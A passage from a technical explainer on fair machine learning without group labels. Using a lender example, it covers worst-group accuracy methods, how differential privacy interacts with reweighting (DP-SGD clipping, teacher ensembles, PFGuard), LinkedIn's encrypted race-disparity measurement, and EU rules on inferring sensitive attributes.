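| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | 72.1 | 38.3 | 72.1 | 78.2 |
| Bird photographs | 69.1 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 60.2 | 48.3 | 82.8 |
| Online comments | 63.2 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 | 48.2 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 41.7 | 50.2 | 60.4 | 75.3 |

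CVaR and training twice each did worse than ordinary training on four of the seven datasets. So did the method from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), which was designed to work without group labels, even for tuning.

MARLA did better than ordinary training on all seven. It takes a trained model and gives more weight to held-out records when the model assigned a lower probability to their true outcome. It then finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which the weighted records vary most, and learns a small correction to the predictions using only those directions. This limits how much the correction can change, but the method still relies on the model's errors, so Gourabathina and colleagues warn that wrongly recorded outcomes can lead to wrong corrections.

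*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for tables of records like the lender's. The method adapts TabPFN, a model pretrained on artificial tables that predicts a new record's outcome by comparing it with labelled examples. It clusters the records within each outcome by TabPFN's internal representation, treats each cluster as a group, and minimizes the loss on the worst cluster. It changes only 8,320 of the model's parameters (0.016%), which control how heavily the model weights each example. Neither training nor tuning requires group labels.

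Averaged over five datasets, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6%. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, scored 46.0%. On census income data from three US states, the worst group's accuracy rose less, from 66.8% to 71.1%, and in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

Some gains of this kind may come from balancing the outcomes rather than from finding hidden groups. Gourabathina and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ordinary model with equal weight on each outcome. On the chest X-rays, this alone raised the worst group's accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6%, almost as much as MARLA did. This retraining takes little compute, so it is a good first thing to try. The lender would gain little from it, though, because 4,800 of its 10,000 borrowers repaid, so its outcomes are already nearly balanced.

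### The cost of a validation set

Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set can be enough for tuning. On the bird photographs, the worst group's accuracy was 86.9% when they tuned on 119 labelled records, but 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, tuning on 993 labelled records gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%.

The lender probably needs more, because it is looking for smaller improvements. Its 1,000 labelled private records include about 100 people from B. If the model is right about 70% of them, the margin of error is 9 points either way. Only about 30 of the 100 repaid, so a true-positive rate of 80% has a margin of 14 points. With this sample, the lender could detect a setting that raises B's accuracy by 20 points but not one that raises it by 5. Trying dozens of settings on so few people also tends to select one that scored well by chance, so the lender should keep some labelled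 records aside for a final measurement.

The public reference dataset can supply a larger validation set. With 500 people from B, the margin of error for B's accuracy shrinks to 4 points. But each reference record must include the group, the outcome, and every feature the model uses, while an attribute classifier needs only the group and some shared features.

When the reference data includes repayment, using it as a validation set takes less work than using an attribute classifier. The lender has to check an attribute classifier on private records, and measuring its accuracy for B to within 3 points takes about 2,780 of them. A validation set needs no such check, and the lender never has to estimate the group of anyone in its private data. Differences between the datasets also matter less, because they affect the result only if they change which setting looks best.

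The lender can also use the same labels for training. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that trains a group predictor on a small labelled set and then minimizes the worst loss among the predicted groups. To reduce a gap in approval rates, the lender is better off using its labels to train an attribute classifier. If it used them for validation, it could choose the model with the smallest gap, but none of the models would have been trained to close it.

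## Keeping the training data private while correcting for groups

The lender may want to publish its model, or give outside researchers artificial records that resemble its own. Either could expose borrowers, because trained models can memorize individual records. Correcting for groups raises the risk for people in B, since the model then relies more heavily on each of their records. Differential privacy limits the exposure, but the standard method cancels much of the correction.

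### The formal guarantee

A random procedure M, such as training a model with added noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set of possible outputs O. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare outputs that break this limit.

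Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular borrower's record was in the training data, and then studies the published model. The table shows how certain that person could become, ignoring δ.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio of probabilities (e^ε) | Greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

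Real attacks usually achieve much less than these limits. Still, the epsilon of 10 that Kim and colleagues use in most of their tests, and describe as conventional, guarantees almost no privacy in the worst case.

Two rules make the guarantee practical. If the lender runs two private procedures on the same data, the total epsilon is at most the sum of their epsilons. Once an output is private, anyone can do further calculations with it without increasing epsilon, as long as they don't go back to the data.

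The amount of noise a calculation needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the standard deviation has to be at least

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × sensitivity / ε

This formula holds for an epsilon below 1. Larger values need other methods of accounting.

Private counts are cheap. If the lender publishes the approval rate in each group, one person can change a count by at most 1, so with an epsilon of 1 per count the noise is typically about 1.4 people. That is 0.14 percentage points of B's rate and 0.016 points of A's. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, compares this noise with ordinary sampling error. The noise in a group's rate shrinks in proportion to the group's size, but sampling error shrinks only with the square root. For B, the noise is about a tenth of the sampling error.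 For a group of 100 people and an epsilon of 0.1, it is three times as large. (One of Watson's examples gives a group of 100 ten times the noise of a group of 10,000. The formula later in the paper gives 100 times, which is right.)

Training is more expensive because the algorithm uses the data thousands of times, and every use adds to the total.

### How clipping cancels the weights

DP-SGD, the standard private training method, computes a gradient for each record, which is a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the error on that record fastest. It clips any gradient longer than a limit C by shrinking it to length C. It then sums the gradients in the batch and adds noise proportional to C.

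Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and a record from B has a gradient of length 0.8. A weight of 5 increases the length to 4, and clipping reduces it to 1, so the record counts 1.25 times as much as it would unweighted, instead of 5 times. A record from A with the same gradient and a weight of 0.556 has a weighted length of 0.444, which clipping doesn't change. If every record had a gradient of this size, the lengths would total 1,000 for B's 1,000 records and 4,000 for A's 9,000 records. B would then have 20% of the influence, instead of the 50% it would have without clipping.

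The lender could raise C to 4, which restores the weights but quadruples the noise. Using smaller weights in the same ratio, 1 for B and 0.111 for A, doesn't help either. Clipping then doesn't change B's gradients, but all the gradients are five times smaller while the noise stays the same.

If the lender instead applies the weights after clipping, a weight of 5 can raise a gradient's length from the limit of 1 to 5, but the noise is still set for a length of 1. The lender would need five times as much noise. Without the extra noise, the true epsilon would be roughly five times the reported one.

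Two methods change the clipping. DP-SGD-F gives each group its own clipping limit, and DPSGD-Global-Adapt scales all the gradients down by a factor that changes during training. Both were designed for classifiers. When Kim and colleagues used them to train an image generator, it almost stopped producing images of the smaller group, as a table below shows.

### Teacher ensembles

A teacher ensemble avoids the conflict by limiting the influence of whole models instead of single records. The lender could use one like this:

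1. Split the 10,000 private records at random into separate slices.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each slice, with no clipping and no noise.
3. Give every teacher a public record, such as a reference record, and have it predict whether that person would repay.
4. Count the predictions as votes, add noise to each count, and keep the answer with the higher noisy count.
5. Train the model for release on the public records and these answers. Keep the teachers secret.

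Each private record is in only one slice, so changing it can change only one teacher. At worst, that teacher's vote moves from one answer to the other, which lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1. The sensitivity is therefore √(1² + 1²) = √2. With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, the formula gives

σ = √(2 × ln 125,000) × √2 / 0.5 = 4.84 × 1.41 / 0.5 = 13.7 votes

Kim and colleagues state the same formula and sensitivity, but the noise level they give for this vote is √(8 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, or 19.4 votes. The 8 should be a 4. This error does not weaken privacy, because it only adds more noise than necessary.

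The noise matters less when there are more teachers. If 600 of 1,000 teachers predict repayment, the margin is 200 votes and the noise almost never reverses the result. If 60 of 100 do, the margin is 20 votes and the noise reverses the result about 15% of the time. Every further question also weakens privacy. To answer 100 questions within the same total epsilon, the lender needs ten times the noise on each, or 137 votes, which reverses even the 600–400 result about 15% of the time.

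Teacher ensembles therefore suit datasets large enough to give hundreds of teachers plenty of records each. The lender's 10,000 records are too few for a strict privacy guarantee. With 100 teachers and 100 questions, the noise would be larger than the total number of votes.

### Balanced sampling in PFGuard

PFGuard, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, uses the freedom that teachers have inside their own slices. It works with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial records and a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator never uses the real data and learns only from the discriminator's output, so the discriminators can serve as teachers. With group labels, the steps are:

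1. Split the private data into slices that each have the same mix of groups as the whole.
2. Have each teacher draw its training batches from its own slice, picking each record with a probability proportional to its importance weight. With two groups, the weight is 0.5 divided by the group's share, which gives the familiar 5 for B and 0.556 for A.
3. Train each teacher to tell the records in its batch from generated ones.
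4. Generate new records, run them through the teachers, combine the teachers' outputs with noise, and use the result to improve the generator.
5. Add the privacy cost of this round to the total and repeat.

Only the generator is released.

The second step is sampling-importance resampling, which draws a first sample from the available distribution, then draws a smaller sample from the first in proportion to the weights. As the first sample grows, the second comes closer to the target distribution.

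Suppose a slice has 100 records, 10 of them from B. A batch of 50 will contain about 25 draws from B, so each B record appears two or three times on average, and the teacher may well memorize it. The guarantee for the generator still holds, because a teacher that has memorized a record still has only one vote. The teachers have no similar guarantee, so anyone who obtained one could learn a great deal about the people from B in its slice.

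Without group labels, PFGuard estimates the weights with a dataset classifier, using the conversion from probabilities to weights described earlier. It then has to slice the data at random, because it can't spread the groups evenly without knowing which records belong to each. Kim and colleagues note that a random slice can have a different mix of groups from the whole dataset, so their proof that the batches converge to equal shares may not hold.

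They advise using no more teachers than there are records in the smallest group, so that each teacher gets at least one of those records on average. They tested this rule with 1,000 teachers on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, by removing more and more of the 8s. Accuracy on 8s fell noticeably once fewer than about 1,000 were left.

For the lender, the rule allows up to 1,000 teachers, but a random split would then leave many of them with nobody from B:

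| Teachers | Records per teacher | Teachers with no B record | Noise in one vote, as a share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 20 | 12% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 50 | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 100 | under 0.01% | 13.7% |

Weighting cannot help a teacher that has no B records. Another 39% of the 1,000 teachers would have only one B record, and that one person would fill half of every batch. The lender would do better with 100 or 200 teachers, although the noise would then be larger relative to the votes.

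### Results on images and tables

In their main test, Kim and colleagues rotated some of the MNIST digits to create a minority group and trained generators on the mixture. A simple program counted the groups in the output by comparing each generated image with the average rotated digit and the average unrotated digit. The program agreed with human labels on 96.5% of a sample of 400 images.

The table gives the divergence from equal group shares, which is 0 when the groups are equal and 0.693 when one is missing. The next column converts this divergence into an approximate split between the smaller and larger group. FID, the measure of image error used earlier, is lower for better images.

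| Generator | Uses true groups? | Epsilon | Divergence | Approximate split | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | None | 0.229 | 18/82 | 32.0 |
| Private, no correction | No | 10 | 0.177 | 21/79 | 78.0 |
| Private, with reweighting | Yes | 13 | 0.009 | 43/57 | 106.9 |
| Private, own clipping limit for each group | Yes | 11 | 0.659 | under 1/over 99 | 90.2 |
| Private, adaptive scaling | No | 10 | 0.693 | 0/100 | 127.0 |
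| PFGuard | Yes | 10 | 0.067 | 32/68 | 83.7 |
| PFGuard, reference set 10% as large as the training data | No | 10 | 0.004 | 46/54 | 89.4 |

Most of the loss in image quality comes from the privacy protection, which raises the FID from 32 to 78. PFGuard's correction adds another 6 to 11 points. Reweighting balances the groups well, but it needed more rounds of training and so used more of the privacy budget. Its FID is doubtful because the paper reports identical image errors for reweighting with true groups and with a 10% reference set.

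Surprisingly, PFGuard did better without group labels than with them, even though the classifier only estimates weights that the labels give exactly. The classifier may have given the rotated digits more than their correct weight, which happened to offset whatever kept the labelled version at 32%. The difference could also be due to chance, since the divergence for the uncorrected private generator had a standard deviation of 0.103, almost as large as the gap between its divergence and the labelled version's.

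All of these figures are averages of the best 3 of 10 runs. Kim and colleagues reported them this way to help the simpler methods, which often failed, but the figures for every method are therefore better than a typical run would give. Selecting runs also weakens the privacy guarantee. If the lender ran the training 10 times with an epsilon of 10 each time and published the generator that best matched its private data, simple addition would put the total epsilon at 100, though more refined accounting would give a lower total.

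The generators in this test build on GS-WGAN, which takes one teacher's gradient for each generated image, clips it and adds noise, instead of counting votes. Changing one private record can at most reverse the clipped gradient, so the sensitivity is twice the clipping limit. The clipping doesn't undo the balancing because it applies to the teacher's output, not to the private records the teacher was trained on.

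In classifiers trained on the generated digits, PFGuard with true groups reduced the equalized odds gap from 17.2 to 6.3 points and left accuracy at 92.7%. On pictures of clothing, the same combination cut the equalized odds gap from 79.5 to 44.9 points and raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, but the demographic parity gap grew from 0.7 to 20.3 points.

PFGuard's results were much weaker under stricter privacy, with an epsilon of 1. A classifier was trained to recognize gender on small synthetic celebrity photographs, generated from a collection with fewer men than women. With one base generator alone, the classifier was right for 1.4% of men and 99.2% of women. Adding PFGuard raised the figure for men only to 18.7%.

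The test closest to the lender's problem used census income data with gender as the sensitive attribute, true group labels and an epsilon of 1. Data from a private generator without correction led to a demographic parity gap of 22 points, which PFGuard reduced to 12. The AUC of the income predictions rose from 0.74 to 0.76.

### The privacy cost of estimating groups

The epsilon of 10 in the last row of the MNIST table depends on how the researchers trained the dataset classifier, because PFGuard's proof requires each private record to affect only one teacher. If the lender trains the classifier on all 10,000 private records, changing one record can change the classifier, which changes the weights of all the other records and the batches of every teacher. With 1,000 teachers, one record could in principle change 1,000 votes. The noise needed would grow from 13.7 votes to about 13,700, many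 times the number of teachers. A real record would change the weights very little, but the guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and the proof no longer limits that change.

Kim and colleagues don't say which private records they used to train their classifier, and they count no privacy loss for training it. They say their approach is similar to that of Choi and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the whole biased dataset and made no claim about privacy. If PFGuard's classifier was also trained on the whole dataset, the stated epsilon doesn't cover the unlabelled result. The generator may not leak anyone's data, but the proof doesn't rule it out. The proof would hold if each teacher had its own classifier, trained only on that teacher's slice of the data.

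The labelled version has a smaller privacy gap of the same kind. Its weights use B's share of the whole dataset, so if one person's group label changed from B to A, every teacher would draw its batches with slightly different probabilities. The lender can close this gap by counting the groups separately in each slice or by treating the group sizes as public.

The lender has several ways to estimate groups, and their costs differ:

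| Source of the weights | Can one private record affect every teacher? | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute classifier trained only on public reference records | No | None, apart from one noisy count |
| Dataset classifier trained separately on each slice | No | None |
| Dataset classifier trained privately on all the records | Yes, but only within a set limit | Its own epsilon, added to the total |
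| Dataset classifier trained on all the records without noise | Yes | No valid guarantee |

The first option is best if the reference records have group labels. A classifier trained on public data doesn't depend on any private record, so each borrower's estimated group depends only on that borrower's features. To calculate the weights, the lender also needs B's share of the private data, which it estimates from the number of records the classifier flags as B. Publishing that number with an epsilon of 0.1 would typically change the count of 1,800 by 14 records and the estimated share by about 0.2 percentage points.

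With the second option, each classifier in a 100-teacher ensemble would have only 100 private records, about 10 of them from B, to compare with the 1,000 public records that all the classifiers share, so its weights would be rough. With the third, the lender might use an epsilon of 2 for the classifier and 8 for the generator, to keep the total at 10.

Setting some private records aside to train the classifier would leave the people in those records with no protection. The records would not train any teacher directly, but they would still influence every teacher through the weights.

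### Protecting only the group label

A weaker privacy guarantee degrades the model much less. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) defines privacy for the sensitive attribute alone, so the two datasets compared in the definition differ only in one person's group. Its example is a company that holds customer records without race and a regulator that holds the customers' race.

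Encryption can let the company and the regulator train a model together without either seeing the other's data, but it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of support vector machines, classifiers that contain copies of some of their training records. If race is one of the features, publishing the classifier reveals the race of the people in those records, however securely it was trained.

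Their simpler method makes the threshold adjustment of Hardt and colleagues private. It takes a model trained without group labels, counts the people in each combination of group, decision and outcome, and adds noise to the counts. It then calculates the decision probabilities that come closest to equalized odds. With an epsilon of 0.5, the noise in each of the lender's counts would typically be about 6 people. In the first lending example, the model approved 240 of the 300 people from B who repaid, so the noise would shift the estimate of B's true-positive rate by about 1.6 percentage points and A's by about 0.1.

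This method needs to know every new applicant's group, but the second method doesn't because it is a private version of the training constraints in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It alternates between choosing a model and finding that model's fairness violations, adding noise to the second step to protect privacy. More rounds would bring the result closer to the best fair model if there were no noise, but keeping the same level of privacy over more rounds requires more noise in each one, so beyond some point extra rounds may make the result worse.

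Neither method's main guarantee covers income, repayment or any other feature. These guarantees would also mean little for proxy labels, because anyone who has a borrower's features and the public reference data can train the same attribute classifier and make the same guess. They make sense when the labels are people's true groups and come from a separate source, such as a regulator or a customer survey.

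In *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024) protect every feature, whereas four of the 13 earlier methods they compare do not. They start with a privately trained classifier and estimate each group's approval rate with a little noise, treating the group sizes as public. They then randomly change some decisions so that the rates match. If the estimated rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B, the lender can bring both to 40% by keeping each approval in A with probability 80% and turning each rejection in B into an approval with probability 14.3%.

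Ghoukasian and Asoodeh make this correction after the private training because noise added later could undo the fairness. The epsilons add up, so estimating the rate for each of the two groups with an epsilon of 0.1 raises the total by 0.2. For the lender, the noise would typically leave a gap of about 1 point between the groups. On census income and credit card data, they report a smaller gap than an earlier private method at the same accuracy and privacy. But their method rejects some applicants at random, and it requires knowing everyone's group.

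### Newer methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on generating tables of artificial records. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) builds balanced sampling into DP-SGD. If every batch has 100 records from each of the lender's groups, a B record has a 10% chance of being in a given batch and an A record has a 1.1% chance. The more often a training run uses a record, the more the run can reveal about it, so the method sets the noise separately for each group. The paper's model, FLIP, also learns an internal representation that looks as similar as possible for the two groups. It aims to make the artificial data fair for any later use, not just for one prediction task.

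FLIP needs the true groups during training, and one step in its privacy argument is doubtful. The model has two parts, an autoencoder that compresses each record and a second model that learns to generate compressed records. Only the autoencoder trains privately. Hyrup and colleagues argue that the second model needs no noise because it uses only the autoencoder's output. But producing that output means using the private records again, so the rule that further calculations on a private result lose no privacy doesn't apply.

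*Fair and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) aims to work without group labels by clustering the records. As with a dataset classifier, the privacy accounting for any such method has to include the clustering if the clusters depend on all the private records. Fazeliasl, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Private, Fair, and Balanced Tabular Data Synthesis*, focus on small datasets, where privacy noise distorts the statistics of small groups most.

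For models that make decisions, privacy and fairness can conflict much less than they do for image generators. Watson reproduces an earlier experiment on census income data with an epsilon of 0.1:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.1% | 13.1 points |
| Private | 84.0% | 13.6 points |
| With a fairness penalty | 79.3% | 5.7 points |
| Private, with a fairness penalty | 83.0% | 4.8 points |

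Private training hardly changed the gap, and adding the penalty cut it by almost two thirds but lowered accuracy by 1 point. In the same experiment with logistic regression, the private model with a fairness condition had a gap of only 0.3 points, but its accuracy was 74.9%, about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

Some groups can be easier to attack than others even when the privacy guarantee is the same for everyone. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well an attacker can tell whether a given record was in the training data, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (certainty). The groups in this test were the ten digits of MNIST. With ordinary training, the average score for the most exposed digit was 4.9 points higher than for the least exposed. With private training, the difference was still 3.5 points.

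The groups with the largest gradients were the most exposed. Yang and colleagues reduce this difference in exposure by giving each group its own clipping limit. For the lender, this would probably work against the correction for B. A weight of 5 makes B's gradients larger, which helps the model learn from B but also makes the people in B easier to identify. A tighter limit for B would take away the extra weight.

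## Privacy and legal limits on inferring people's groups

Private training limits what a published model reveals about individual borrowers. It doesn't protect the lender's file of proxy labels, which gives a probable race for each of 10,000 people who never supplied one. Someone could steal the file or use it to discriminate, and in some places the law restricts creating it.

### Arguments for and against guessing

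*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system LinkedIn uses to measure racial disparities, and begins with the dangers of holding data on race. Outsiders might identify individuals from results that look anonymous. A company might reuse the data to discriminate, face liability under discrimination law, or lose its users' trust. These harms fall hardest on the people the measurement should protect, and they grow with the amount of data and the time a company keeps it.

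Guessing people's race carries some risks that asking them doesn't. Survey respondents choose to take part and pick their own category, but people whose race a classifier guesses usually don't know about it, so they can't refuse or correct a mistake. The lender's classifier labels 1,800 borrowers B, but 900 of them belong to A. If someone later used the file to offer B borrowers worse loans, those 900 would get them too. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, objects to accurate guesses as well, because they reduce people's control over how they define themselves.

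But without an estimate of group membership, unfairness can go unnoticed. If the lender's model approves 50% of A and 30% of B, a lender with no group information sees only an overall approval rate of 48%. Osoba and colleagues conclude that companies should limit the risks of measuring rather than stop measuring. Papageorgiou adds that preventing discrimination is one of the aims of data protection law.

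She argues that guessing people's race is in one respect safer than asking for it, because a thief who steals only their names and addresses still has to work out their race. This advantage disappears if the lender stores the guesses with the names, so the lender should delete them soon after use.

### What a fairer model reveals about groups

Even if the lender deletes every label, the model's predictions might reveal borrowers' groups. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, tested whether fairness corrections make groups easier to infer. They trained a model to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, using nine times as many photographs of one gender as of the other. A fairness correction during training cut the model's equalized odds gap from 21.7 to 5.6 points. The table shows the percentage of guesses about a person's gender that an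 attacker's classifier got right, where chance is 50%.

| What the attacker sees | Original model | Fairer model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 56.5 | 47.5 | 75.2 |
| The model's internal representation of each photograph | 83.4 | 82.9 | 87.6 |

The correction made the predictions useless to an attacker who saw only the fairer model, because it brought the two groups' scores closer together. It hardly changed the model's internal representation, so publishing the whole model would reveal much more than publishing its predictions.

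An attacker who saw both models did much better. The correction tends to lower scores for the larger group and raise them for the smaller one, so a change in someone's score is a clue to their group. An attacker could get both sets of predictions by querying a public service before and after the company fixes a bias. The attack's accuracy varied, and on FairFace photographs it was only 53.4%.

A company can reduce this risk by withdrawing the old model when it releases the new one. Rounding the scores also gives some protection. Private training with an epsilon of 0.85 cut the accuracy of the two-model attack on predictions from 75.2% to 57.3%, but it also made the model less accurate at its main task.

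Announcing that a model is fair can also help an attacker infer people's groups. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) describes an attack that starts with a rough guess of everyone's group and then corrects it. Suppose a model approved 50 of the 100 people in its training data, and an attacker guesses that 20 of the 100 belong to group B. If the model approved only 4 of those 20, the approval rates would be 20% for group B and 57.5% for group A. An attacker who knows that the model approves both groups at the same rate can tell that some guesses are wrong, and changes the least certain ones until the rates match. The attacker needs the model's predictions for the people it was trained on.

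In other attacks, the attacker tries to recover facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of borrowers who belong to B. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes fairness training as a defense. The company trains the model as usual, then trains it further on data with a different mix of groups, adding a penalty for violating equalized odds.

### How LinkedIn measures gaps without storing labels

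About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. The company first tried to measure disparities from these members alone, with statistical corrections for who chooses to respond. The corrected estimates got the direction of the disparities right, but their size was unreliable, and each new AI system would have needed its own correction.

LinkedIn now combines the survey with BISG. Each member has six probabilities, one per census category, and counts toward each group in proportion to those probabilities.

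Two teams run the calculation. The fairness team has the race probabilities, and the product team has the results of the system under test, such as how well it ranked each member. Neither team may see the other's data, so they work as follows:

1. The fairness team adds random errors to the survey answers and combines them with the BISG probabilities. It slightly lowers any probability above 0.825, so that nobody can recognize survey answers by their near-certainty.
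2. It encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
3. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own table, with encrypted IDs and encrypted test results.
4. The fairness team adds its own encryption to the IDs in the product team's table. Because the order of the two encryptions doesn't matter, each member now has the same code in both tables. The fairness team matches the rows and deletes the codes.
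5. It decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to add up the test results for each group. The encryption allows adding and multiplying by known numbers, so the results stay hidden.
6. It multiplies each group's total and count by the same random number and sends both to the product team, which decrypts them and divides one by the other. The random number cancels out, so the product team learns each group's average but not its total or count.

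Both teams destroy their keys at the end. LinkedIn also requires legal approval and a minimum number of people for each measurement, since comparing two results that differ by one person could expose that person.

LinkedIn can recreate the deleted table of guesses because it still has the surnames and locations. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the encryption protects members from careless or curious employees but not from a company decision to misuse the data.

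### Randomized response

The random errors in the first step come from randomized response, a form of differential privacy that changes each person's answer before anyone uses it. With six categories, the procedure keeps the true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. With an epsilon of 2, e^ε is 7.39, so it keeps the true answer 7.39/12.39 = 59.6% of the time and switches to each of the others 8.1% of the time. The ratio of 59.6 to 8.1 is 7.39, the largest that this epsilon allows.

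Suppose 10% of respondents belong to a certain group. The table shows the share of the altered answers that name that group, and the probability that a person recorded in the group really belongs to it.

| Epsilon | True answers kept | Answers naming the group | Chance that a recorded member is a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 15.2% | 23% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 13.2% | 45% |
| 4.5 | 94.7% | 10.4% | 91% |

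An analyst who knows epsilon can work out the true share from the altered answers, as the lender worked out B's share from its classifier's labels.

LinkedIn uses an epsilon of 4.5, which changes only about one answer in 19. Osoba and colleagues concede that this is weak on its own and say that the encryption and deletion provide most of the protection. The noise is meant to stop someone from identifying survey respondents by comparing repeated runs. But LinkedIn doesn't keep the altered answers, so each run presumably draws new ones, and the epsilons add up. Someone who saw a respondent's altered answers from several runs could guess the true answer by taking the most common one.

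### What LinkedIn found, and what it could miss

LinkedIn has published results for two ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial gaps in either. It tested the encrypted calculation on artificial data with known answers, and the results were within 0.0003 of the correct values.

LinkedIn's method can miss disparities between groups. Weighting by probability can understate a gap, as Chen and colleagues showed, and LinkedIn's margins of error cover only sampling error, not mistakes in the BISG probabilities. The company also reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two groups with equal margins of error, this requires a gap about 40% larger than a direct test of the difference would.

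LinkedIn also excluded members outside the US and members in some states with strict privacy laws from the test population. In the second test, every group's ranking quality was below 80% of the figure for the full test dataset, and Osoba and colleagues think these exclusions are the most likely reason.

Airbnb and Meta have similar systems:

| Company | What it measures | Source of race estimates | Main protection | Outside partners |
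|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Gaps in accepted bookings | An outside company | Hiding each person among others with the same details | Yes |
| Meta | Gaps in who sees ads | BISG | Noise in the published totals | Yes |
| LinkedIn | Gaps in rankings and recommendations | BISG and a survey | Encryption, and noise in the survey answers | No |

Osoba and colleagues argue that adding noise to each person's survey answers protects people better than adding it to the totals, because the protection applies before anyone combines the data. But LinkedIn adds noise only to the survey answers, so members whose race or ethnicity it estimates with BISG alone get no formal differential privacy guarantee. Meta adds noise to totals that include every member's data.

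### Whether EU law treats a guess as sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of special categories of personal data, such as race and ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a lender that infers only those needs an ordinary legal basis but not an exception.

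Papageorgiou concludes that a guess about someone's ethnicity is specially protected even if it is wrong. EU law treats opinions and assessments of a person as personal data, and information doesn't have to be true to count. The surname and postcode behind the guess probably count too, because the lender uses them to reveal ethnicity. (She cites a 2017 ruling on exam scripts for the principle that data are sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive facts from them. The EU's Court of Justice set out that principle in 2022, in a Lithuanian case on officials' declarations of interests.)

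Some scholars would treat ordinary data such as postcodes as sensitive only if they allow a reliable guess about a person's group, so a more accurate classifier strengthens the case for protecting its inputs. An estimate for a whole dataset, such as "10% of borrowers belong to B", may fall outside the rules because it describes no individual. It is less clear whether the rules cover importance weights, which can reveal a borrower's group without naming it. Using a dataset classifier therefore may not exempt a lender from the rules.

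### The exception for detecting bias

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, created an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that judge people's creditworthiness. It let them use special categories of data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the exception is now in a new Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes entered into force on 27 July. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the exception is no longer limited to providers of high-risk systems.

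The test is still strict, as EU data protection authorities had asked in a January 2026 joint opinion summarized by the National Law Review. The wording on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* applies on top of the GDPR and requires safeguards for people's rights. It also sets several conditions, the first being that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. The 2024 version also required limits on reuse and access, deletion of the data once the bias was corrected, and a written explanation of why the data were necessary.

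The amendment also postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The permission to use sensitive data is therefore in force before many providers have to meet the Act's requirements on biased data. A separate proposal to change EU data and privacy rules was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the relevant GDPR rules may change too.

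### Guessing or asking under the strict test

Data use is necessary, in Papageorgiou's account, only if no reasonable alternative would intrude less and work about as well. She compares guessing people's ethnicity with asking them:

- Guessing usually intrudes more. It uses surnames and addresses as well as the guess, and it leaves people no say. Asking, however, creates a record that is easier to misuse.
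- True answers usually measure bias better, except where the discrimination depends on perceived race.
- A company doesn't have to choose an alternative that is impossible or extremely expensive. But the word "strictly" might mean that it must show that it can't correct the bias at all without sensitive data.
- Some guesses may be unreasonable however useful they are, such as inferring sexual orientation from a face.

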